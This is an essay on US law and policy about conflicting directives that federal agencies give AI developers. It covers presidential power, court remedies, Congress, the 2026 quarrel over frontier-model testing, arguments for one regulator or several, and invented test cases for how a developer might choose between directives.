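Even if every agency takes part and votes honestly, the result may not make sense. Suppose three agencies agree to block a model only if it adds serious cyber risk and attackers cannot already get the same help elsewhere. Both points came up in June 2026. According to Fortune, officials maintained that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards unlocked dangerous abilities, while Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things.

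| Agency | Is the risk serious? | Is it new? | Block the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency's view is consistent. B thinks the model is dangerous but that blocking it would achieve little, because attackers have other models. C thinks the model can do something new but that its safeguards keep the risk small. Whoever picks the voting method decides the outcome, because the agencies release the model by two votes to one if they vote on whether to block it, but block it if they vote on each question and then apply their agreed rule.

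Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal scholars, described this problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge two claims and whether both are true. No method can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of opinions from the members
- give every member equal weight
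- settle each question only by the members' answers to it, using the same rule for every question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

With three agencies, the problem arises only when one answers yes/yes, one yes/no and one no/yes. If each agency answered each question at random, this would happen in 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations of answers, or about 9 percent. Real agencies don't answer at random, and their different missions could make the pattern more or less common. An agency that defends networks may tend to see every risk as serious, while one that follows foreign hackers may know that they already have the same tools.

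Each voting method has a drawback. If the agencies vote on the two questions separately, B can get the release it wants by falsely answering that the risk is not serious. If they vote only on whether to block the model, B has no such reason to lie, but the government will struggle to explain the decision. It would be releasing the model even though most agencies consider the risk serious, most consider it new, and the rule says to block models whose risk is both. The next developer could not tell from that decision what standard its own model has to meet.

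The export committees vote on the license, and the rules require a department to give reasons only if it recommends denial. In this example, A would have to explain its position, but B and C could approve the license without saying why. Officials might not notice that most of the agencies agreed with each half of A's argument. They could find this out by making every agency answer both questions in writing, but someone would still have to decide whether to follow the majority vote on the license or the majority answers to the two questions.

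## What the President, Congress and the courts can settle

In export licensing the last appeal goes to the President, and many people assume that every disagreement between agencies ends there. If they are right, a developer with conflicting directives only has to find out what the President wants. The argument has three premises:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the President.
2. The agencies that direct AI developers exercise that power.
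3. When people exercise someone else's power, that person's word prevails over theirs.

The first premise comes straight from Article II of the Constitution. Lawyers have argued about the other two since the early nineteenth century.

### Decisions that Congress assigns to a named official

Congress often names the official who is to use a power it creates. *Kendall v. United States* (1838) concerned a law that required a Treasury official to work out what the Post Office owed some mail contractors, and required the Postmaster General to credit them with that amount. Postmaster General Amos Kendall thought the award was too high and withheld about $39,000. His side argued that he answered only to the President. The Supreme Court held that he had to pay, because Congress can give an official a duty that the President has no power to cancel.

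During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Nobody doubted that the order was genuine, but in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Supporters of a strong presidency can distinguish both cases from most directives to AI developers. Kendall had no discretion, because another official had already fixed the sum, and Truman had no statute to rely on. With most directives to AI developers, Congress has passed a law and an official has real discretion in applying it.

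Two law professors disagreed about who controls that discretion. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, had worked in the Clinton White House, where the President often told agencies what rules to write. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), she argued that courts should assume the President may direct a cabinet secretary's decisions unless Congress says otherwise, because Congress knows the secretary works for him. She assumed the opposite for independent commissions. Peter Strauss of Columbia argued in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that the President may consult, press and fire officials, but that the decision still belongs to the official Congress named. He thought officials would take the law and the evidence more seriously if they believed the decision was theirs than if they thought they had to obey.

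Under unitary executive theory, which goes further than Kagan did, the Constitution itself gives the President control of all executive decisions, so Congress cannot reserve any for a secretary. Presidents' own orders don't fit this theory well. For example, a clause in Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity preserves the legal authority of agencies and "the head thereof", according to the White House text. The phrase is boilerplate, but it would be pointless if agency heads had no authority of their own.

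The disagreement matters less when the President can fire the official. In 1833 Andrew Jackson wanted to stop depositing federal money in the Bank of the United States. Congress had left that decision to the Treasury Secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson fired him and appointed Roger Taney, who signed the order within days. Until Taney signed, the old arrangement remained legally in force. Likewise, an agency's directive to a developer normally stands until the responsible official or a successor changes it.

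How much the President can do directly depends on the statute:

| Decision | Whom Congress named | What the President can clearly do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting exports | The President, with the Commerce Secretary acting for him | Tell Commerce how to decide |
| Imposing sanctions; giving defense orders priority | The President | Use the power himself or through a department |
| Excluding a supplier under section 4713 | The head of the agency | Press that official to act, or replace him |
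| Licensing a commercial radio network | The FCC's commissioners | Replace the commissioners |

If Commerce and the Pentagon disagreed about an export, President Trump would have a firm legal basis for deciding the matter. His legal basis would be weaker if he tried to designate a supplier himself under section 4713.

### *Slaughter* and Executive Order 14215

Until 2026, some agencies were partly outside the President's control. FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution puts one person, the President, in charge of executing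 the laws, and that the President cannot be responsible for officials he cannot fire. The majority overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The ruling strongly supports the second premise. Roberts treated a commission as exercising executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. The ruling supports the third premise less, because the justices decided whom the President can fire, not whether he can make an official's decision himself. Roberts wrote that such officers "exercise the President's power, not their own", which sounds like the full unitary theory. But he also cited *Youngstown* as a reminder that the President is not all-powerful, and he mentioned *Kendall* only in a footnote on another point.

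Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote while President that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the Comptroller of the Treasury, the official who settled the government's accounts. The majority pointed out that James Madison had wanted the President to be able to remove the Comptroller. Jefferson and Madison could both be right, since a President might be free to remove the Comptroller but not to change how he settled the accounts.

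The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case the same day, but did not decide whether the President can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom a department head appointed. The answer could affect the Commerce Secretary's appointee who chairs the committee that rules on disputed export licenses, if that chair counts as an officer.

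Trump had already claimed the power to interpret the law for executive branch officials, as well as the power to fire them. In Executive Order 14215, signed on February 18, 2025, he made his own and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on everyone in the executive branch. Officials may not argue for a different reading in regulations, guidance or court without permission. He also told the independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

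The order could resolve some conflicts. If BIS thought that answering a foreign user's question was an export and the Pentagon's lawyers disagreed, the Attorney General could settle the matter for both. But agencies can agree about the law and still want different things. The review of regulations also wouldn't normally cover an is-informed letter, and the Attorney General's opinion doesn't bind judges or developers.

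After *Slaughter*, a President who personally decides between two agencies can usually get his way, provided that some statute allows the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned in a separate opinion that a company out of favor with the White House might survive an FCC investigation but then face an FTC rule and a prosecution for a new offense. Consistent directives from such a government might leave a developer no better off.

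### Knowing what the President has decided

Developers usually hear from officials who say they speak for the President, rather than from the President himself, and those officials may be mistaken, out of date or exaggerating. A developer may also have trouble confirming that a caller is an official. In 2025 the FBI investigated someone who had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to senators, governors and business executives. Weeks later the State Department warned that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to foreign ministers.

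A genuine message can also be premature. On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing. Trump signed an order on the subject on June 2. A company that started complying on the evening of May 20 would have been following a policy that did not yet exist.

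Social media posts are easier to trace than phone calls, but their legal effect is often unclear. In July 2017 Trump tweeted that transgender people could not serve in the military. The next day General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the services to change nothing until the President had sent his direction to the Defense Secretary and the Secretary had issued guidance. In October 2020 Trump tweeted that he had authorized the declassification of all documents about the Russia investigation. His chief of staff then told a federal judge, under oath, that the President had not meant the tweets as declassification orders.

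If generals and government lawyers wait for paperwork, a developer can reasonably ask for it too. A signed letter that names a statute shows who made the decision and what power they claim, which a social media post or phone call may not. In 2026 companies often got neither a clear standard nor a public explanation, which Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, called "vibe policymaking".

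### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's main attempt to coordinate the agencies is the Super Intelligence Force of October 2026. DNI Jay Clayton and the FTC's chairman lead it, and its members include the vice president, the Defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) also lists as a co-chair Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Before *Slaughter*, the FTC's chairman would have been an odd choice to lead a White House task force, as the head of an independent commission.

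The force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It will then make recommendations to Trump. In November the White House said Trump had formally established the force, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is unclear what document he used or whether he gave the force any power over agencies or companies. Nobody has reported that it can grant an export license, cancel a contract or overrule a department. Some members can do such things, but only through the offices they already hold.

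Its members also disagree. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow development. Kupor told her there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win, but officials who share that goal can still disagree about whether to let a bank in Brazil use a model. Kupor also suggested that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

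The reporting line of CAISI, Commerce's testing center, has become less clear. In the spring, Lutnick invited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a story in The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. An Associated Press story published by ABC News in November describes the arrangement as informal. The head of NIST, which is part of Commerce, is still the center's acting director.

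Some people think the move could bring the center more influence and money. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the AI industry. The center has already stopped publishing its reports, which Congress asked about in August. The more immediate problem for a developer is that it won't be able to tell from the letterhead whether a request from CAISI now reflects the views of Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or the center's own scientists.

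None of this had made the agencies' messages consistent by early December, as their differing statements about encryption showed. The force was only two months old and may still improve. But even if it got every agency to say the same thing, each would keep the legal powers Congress gave it.

### What courts can settle

A final court judgment can settle a dispute as no task force can, because officials who disobey it risk contempt and the President cannot lawfully overrule it. Courts can also act quickly in urgent cases. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* less than eight weeks after Truman's order, and a judge provisionally blocked the measures against Anthropic about three weeks after the Pentagon's designations. But final judgments usually take far longer. The export restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which was too short for an ordinary lawsuit to reach judgment.

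A court judgment also normally protects only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that judges probably have no power to block a policy for everyone. If Legion LegalTech had won its case over the June export order, a judge could have protected Legion's access without restoring the model to Anthropic's other customers.

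The justices in *CASA* left open two wider remedies. One is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The other is a court order setting aside an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, though this remedy is seldom available against export controls.

A developer cannot count on another company's victory either. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the government had lost a case about citizenship for Filipino veterans of the Second World War and dropped its appeal. When another veteran raised the same point, the Supreme Court let the government argue it again. The justices wanted several courts to consider hard questions before one answer became final. That is sensible for the legal system, but it means the next company may have to pay to litigate the same question. Meanwhile, courts may disagree, as the two that ruled on Anthropic's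 designations did about the Pentagon's motives.

Courts also refuse to answer hypothetical questions, so a developer cannot ask a judge what to do if two agencies someday give it conflicting orders. But it can sometimes sue before breaking a rule. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug companies challenged a labeling rule that they otherwise had to obey at great expense or defy at the risk of prosecution. The Supreme Court let them proceed because the choice was already hurting them. A developer that had already received two incompatible orders would have at least as strong a case for an early hearing.

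Such a lawsuit might help even before a judge ruled. The Justice Department represents most agencies in court, and under Executive Order 14215 its lawyers cannot take a legal position that contradicts the Attorney General's. If a developer sued Commerce and the Pentagon together, the same lawyers would have to explain how the developer could obey both orders. They might find it easier to get one agency to withdraw its order.

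### What Congress can do

Congress can settle a conflict between agencies more fully than the President or the courts can, because it creates the agencies and most of their powers. It could give one official the final decision, or specify that one agency's order suspends a conflicting order from another. It could also bar agencies from punishing a company for obeying either of two conflicting orders.

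Congress can give the executive branch a power more easily than it can take it back, which Gorsuch called a "ratchet effect". Granting the power takes a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep it can veto the law taking it away, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress does sometimes override one. It passed the restriction on Pentagon contracts that hurt Ligado over Trump's veto, as part of an annual defense bill. Members who want to reassign authority over AI will probably have the best chance if they attach their proposal to a bill that most of Congress thinks it must pass.

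*Slaughter* also limits Congress's power to create independent agencies. The Brennan Center has proposed an independent authority to test and perhaps license AI models. If it issued licenses, the President could almost certainly fire its members at will, because licensing means applying the law to private companies. Congress might have more freedom with a body that only tested models and reported to legislators, because the Supreme Court distinguished enforcement from work "of an investigative and informative nature". Legislators who want independent testers may therefore have to keep them separate from the licensing officials.

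The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to restrain a commission whose members the President can fire. Congress can require a quorum, so that the commission cannot act with too few members, or require more than a simple majority for important decisions. Requiring more than a simple majority would give the other party a say if no party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Both methods can also stop a commission from acting when it needs to. In June 2025, departures left the FCC with two members, and it had no quorum for about two weeks. A developer waiting for a commission to lift an order could lose a lot of money in that time.

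### Why an executive order does not displace state AI laws

President Trump's December 2025 actions against state AI laws did not repeal any of them or excuse companies from obeying them. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had those laws.

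The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. A federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive order issued without similar power is only an instruction to the President's own staff.

The Supreme Court applied this limit firmly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens whom American authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three, even though Bush was trying to honor a treaty. The Court makes an exception for some agreements with foreign governments, which it used in 2003 to strike down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. That exception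 would be hard to extend to a domestic policy on AI.

Trump's advisers seem to understand the limit. In the December order, Trump asked them to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, and in March 2026 he unveiled a legislative framework for AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Congress showed reluctance to override state rules in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

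A developer could therefore face a state law that conflicts with a federal official's request. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a federal official asked a developer to keep such an incident quiet, the request alone would not excuse the developer from reporting it. If the official had lawfully classified the information, federal law would prevail, and the developer should tell California that it could not report everything.

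## The case for one lead agency and the case for several

Congress or the President could spare developers many conflicting directives by putting one lead agency in charge of AI models. Officials spent much of 2026 fighting over which agency should test the strongest models before release, and ended up dividing the job. People were arguing about whether such divisions are wasteful long before AI, and they still are.

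### The quarrel over who tests models

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days the announcement was removed from the web. CAISI's staff were ordered to take it down but were not told why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

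CAISI had rivals for the testing work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office had been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. The office also proposed a testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes someone who called the dispute between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight".

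Each side had sensible reasons. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and the intelligence agencies know more about hacking than Commerce does. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, though he also wanted Commerce to have a role (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

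Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not run it. Models might also help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty, and CAISI had a head start in building the necessary expertise.

Other advisers wanted as little testing as possible. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 that would have allowed developers to give the government up to 90 days to study a model before release. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, after hearing from David Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary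 reviews could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order's benefits justified the delay to new models, but wondered whether CAISI could handle the work. They cited an analyst who counted six model releases in three months. At that rate, a 90-day window would leave officials with about six models under review at any time, and a 30-day window would leave them with about two.

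Even officials who took the danger seriously disagreed about their roles. Treasury Secretary Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, and the two argued over who was responsible for what, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Someone in the tech industry, speaking to Axios, questioned what expertise Treasury had in software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually handle.

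### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump finally signed on June 2, cut the 90 days to 30. It gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the tests and the voluntary framework. The White House text does not mention CAISI.

One important decision belongs to a single official, the NSA's director, who chooses which models to label "covered frontier models". Developers cannot refuse the label, though they can refuse to hand over a model. Breaking Defense reported that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest".

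A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible and work alongside the NSA. He argued in a letter that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

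The White House finished the framework in August and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model must be state of the art and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither condition clearly. The 30-day review comes with secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use the model. Officials from several offices take part, so the framework did not create a lead agency either.

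Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, some of which want to run their own safety tests. After Commerce's June order against Anthropic, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the framework licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

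The NSA's wish for access to all models could mean several things, as DiMolfetta points out. The agency might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government machines, or use it to test the security of classified networks. A developer could easily agree to the first, but might hesitate to put its weights on government machines.

Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that Commerce was still competing for influence with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in September. One source described the office as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

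### What a lead agency would improve

A lead agency would give developers one place to send a model and one set of tests to prepare for. Someone who works closely with the government told Axios in May that industry needed "some clarity" and did not want to recreate the process "on the fly" for each new model. But passing the lead agency's tests would protect a developer from export orders or contract terms only if Congress wrote that protection into law.

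One agency can also decide faster than a committee. In May, weeks after Mythos appeared, the government still had no policy, partly because officials could not agree. But Commerce's letter to Anthropic, the fastest major decision of the year, shows the danger of one agency acting alone. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to DiMolfetta.

Accountability is a stronger argument for a single agency. CAISI belongs to Commerce, but when Senator Budd wanted it to publish again, he wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, with copies to the secretaries of Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the NSA's director. A developer trying to find out who had made a decision would have the same difficulty. Still, having one responsible official helps only if outsiders can see what that official did. It is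 public knowledge that the NSA's director decides which models to label, but few people can judge whether he labels the right ones.

The last main argument against having several agencies is that companies can shop for a friendly regulator. Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, switched its regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007, shortly before the mortgage crisis. That office depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had a reason to attract and please them. Congress voted to abolish it in 2010.

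AI developers cannot switch regulators by changing their charter, as a bank can, but they and their rivals can choose which official to call first. Amazon's chief executive did this when he called Bessent about Anthropic.

### Evidence from bank examiners

Banking also provides some of the best evidence on how overlapping regulators behave. Many state-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this rotation as a natural experiment. Because a schedule determined whose turn it was, a bank in trouble could not pick the gentler examiner, and the economists could compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank.

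Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations. More banks failed in states where the gap between the two supervisors was wider. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy seemed to matter more.

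The study supports having a second examiner, who apparently caught problems that the first had excused. It also shows that overlap produces inconsistent messages even when two agencies use the same rating scale and have nearly the same job. The agencies that deal with AI developers have much less in common, so their messages would probably differ more.

Choice among regulators is not always harmful. In *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), Richard Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that banks that switched federal regulators tended to earn more afterward without taking more risk. This suggests that many were looking for a regulator that understood their business. An AI developer might likewise prefer CAISI to the NSA because CAISI knows more about testing models, not because the developer expects an easier test.

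### What several agencies would improve

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau objected to reformers who treated all overlap between agencies as waste. He pointed out that engineers build backups into aircraft because any part can fail. If the parts fail independently, each backup greatly reduces the chance that they all fail at once.

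Suppose three agencies test a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if half of each agency's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will miss it about 10 percent of the time, and adding more agencies with the same blind spot will hardly help.

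The June order is weak on this point because Trump told three agencies to develop a single classified testing process. A developer may have to deal with all three without getting three independent tests. Keeping CAISI's own tests alongside the NSA's, as Budd wanted, would provide more redundancy. Gizmodo reported that CAISI would probably continue testing internally, but outside researchers can no longer use its published results to check anyone's work.

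Redundancy also increases false alarms if any agency can block a release. If each of the three wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to 27 percent of them. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann analyzed this trade-off at NASA in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). A structure that makes it harder to launch an unsafe shuttle also tends to ground more safe ones. For AI, the right balance depends on how bad a wrongful release would be compared with a wrongful delay, which officials disagreed about in May.

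Unlike a backup part in an aircraft, a backup agency can change how hard the first one works. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Ting modeled agencies that care about a result but find the work burdensome. Each may do less when it expects the other to do the job, so adding a second agency can make failure more likely.

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, suggested in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) that Congress can counter such laziness by making agencies compete. An agency that might lose influence to a rival has a reason to develop expertise and share what it knows. But competition can go wrong if an agency can win more easily by obstructing its rival than by doing better work. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging, because officials took down an announcement of CAISI's agreements and stopped its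 public reports, and neither step improved anyone else's tests.

Neal Katyal, a law professor who later served as acting solicitor general, was more concerned about abuse of power. In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), he argued that Congress had become too passive to restrain presidents, so departments should restrain each other. He wanted departments to overlap, civil servants to be protected, and agencies to review each other's actions. He also proposed an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies, to keep overlaps from ending in deadlock.

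Because the departments all work for the same President, they can check each other only on matters he has not decided, and he can dismiss officials who cause friction he dislikes. But he decides few matters personally. If Commerce had needed the Pentagon's agreement to restrict a model in June 2026, someone would at least have had to ask what the NSA would lose.

A second agency's veto protects a developer when it applies to orders against the company, because mistaken orders become rarer. If the company needs permission from both agencies, however, mistaken refusals become more common, as Ligado found when it had the FCC's approval but could not get the Pentagon's cooperation. Katyal's argument is therefore much stronger for restrictions than for approvals, at least if wrongful restrictions are the main worry.

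Several agencies may also be harder for industry to capture, because a company that wins over one regulator still has to win over the others. A single agency may also have conflicting duties. Congress had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, then split the commission in 1974 because critics thought the promotion was weakening the regulation. Each candidate to lead on AI has a similar problem. Commerce wants American companies to sell more, the NSA wants to break into foreign networks, and Treasury may care more about banks than about other targets.

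An essay in War on the Rocks replies that having no proper institution is worse. It argues that in June, unverified claims by private companies determined what the government did, and calls this "the very definition of capture". This is a persuasive argument for having officials who can check companies' claims, but it does not show that they should all work for one agency. A company could more easily mislead a single agency with no rival to question its conclusions.

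The case for several agencies is strongest in testing, where a second opinion can reveal a mistake, while the case for one is strongest when telling the developer what to do with the results.

### One developer with several principals

Economists have a model for what happens when several bodies give instructions to the same company without agreeing first. They call the bodies "principals" and the company their "agent", whose choices the principals try to influence with rewards or penalties. In *Common Agency* (1986), by B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, each principal sets its own incentives, and the agent chooses whatever leaves it best off once they are all added up.

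They found that the principals together pay as little as possible for the action the agent takes, but that it is often not the action they would have chosen as a group. The principals get the best action only when, acting as one, they would lose nothing by being unable to watch the agent directly.

Anyone can see when an AI model is released, but directives about release dates can still differ from the offers in the principal-agent model. Principals in that model pay for the rewards they offer, so they have a reason not to offer more than the result is worth to them. An agency that threatens a penalty loses very little by making it larger.

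A simplified example shows why that matters. Agency A wants a developer to delay a model for one week, and agency B wants seven. Each penalizes the developer in proportion to the square of the distance from its preferred delay, so being two weeks off costs four times as much as being one week off. If *a* and *b* are the weights on the penalties, a delay of *x* weeks costs the developer:

*a*(*x* − 1)² + *b*(*x* − 7)²

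This is lowest when *x* = (*a* + 7*b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is the average of the two preferred delays, weighted by the penalties.

| What the agencies do | Weights (A, B) | Developer's delay | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both state their true preference | 1, 2 | 5 weeks | 24 |
| B raises its penalty | 1, 5 | 6 weeks | 30 |
| A raises its penalty in response | 2.5, 5 | 5 weeks | 60 |
| B keeps its original penalty but demands ten weeks | 1, 2 | 7 weeks | 54 |

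The model's danger and what people know about it are the same in every row. B moves the release by a week just by raising its penalty. When A responds, the original date returns, but the developer pays two and a half times as much. B does better by exaggerating, since asking for ten weeks gets it exactly the seven it wanted.

Each agency's weight in the five-week compromise comes from powers that Congress gave it for other purposes. BIS can threaten prison, while CAISI cannot compel anyone, so CAISI's weight is close to zero. CAISI could have the government's best evidence about how long a model needs and still barely affect the release date, unless it persuaded a more powerful agency. Five weeks would be a reasonable compromise if each agency's weight matched the harm that a badly timed release would do to the people it protects.

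The example leaves out the money developers lose by waiting. Adding a cost of *x*² for the delay would shorten the first row's five weeks to 3.75. Squared penalties are also too small for some laws. A developer that exports a model one day before it has a required license may commit a crime, so it cannot treat an early release as a small deviation that it can pay for.

The example also doesn't prove that one agency would do better. Suppose the evidence supports a delay of four weeks. The two agencies with weights of 1 and 2 produce a delay that is one week too long, whereas either agency alone would be wrong by three weeks. A lead agency improves the decision only if its judgment is better than the compromise it replaces. However, it would spare the developer the penalties, because the developer could satisfy one agency completely.

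### Coordinating agencies without merging them

Agencies can stop giving a company conflicting directives without merging. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that overlapping authority is common and often lasting. Congress sometimes divides power on purpose, and sometimes because each committee wants a role for the agency it oversees. Merging agencies is expensive and may only move their disagreements inside a single agency. Freeman and Rossi preferred formal agreements between agencies, duties to consult, and joint rules, with the White House pushing agencies to use them.

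One of their main examples concerns cars. The Transportation Department sets fuel economy standards, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases from the same vehicles. Cars emit less carbon dioxide mainly by burning less fuel, so carmakers faced two federal programs, plus California's own, that covered much of the same engineering. In 2010 the two agencies issued their standards together for model years 2012 to 2016, and California agreed to accept the federal standards. The requirements still differed, partly because the EPA gave credit for better air conditioners, but carmakers could satisfy all of them with one national fleet.

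This took a President who wanted a deal and carmakers that needed one. Two of the carmakers had just gone through bankruptcy with government help. Joint rules also don't protect companies from reversals. The same two agencies loosened later standards in 2020, though they did so together.

Officials from several agencies now review AI models together in one 30-day period, which is closer to the carmakers' arrangement than to a single regulator. An important difference is that any carmaker could read the standards before designing a car.

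## Which directive a developer should follow

A developer that receives incompatible messages this week cannot wait for the agencies to coordinate. It needs a way of choosing between them, and at least six rules seem reasonable:

- Do what the President said most recently.
- Obey the strictest directive.
- Obey the agency with the clearest statutory authority.
- Obey the agency with the most expertise.
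- Act on its own judgment about safety.
- Comply provisionally, in whatever way is easiest to reverse, while seeking a ruling.

The invented cases in this table test all six.

| Case | One message | The other message | The President's latest word | The developer's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | CAISI writes that a new model is fit for release | BIS sends a letter requiring a license before any foreigner uses it | A post that evening saying the model should go out to the world | The safeguards are good enough |
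| Withdrawal | The FTC orders the developer to withdraw a model by Friday and then delete it, because it misused medical records to train it | A Pentagon contract forbids the developer to interrupt the service | NSPM-11, which opposes letting vendors disable military systems | Soldiers would be in danger without the model |
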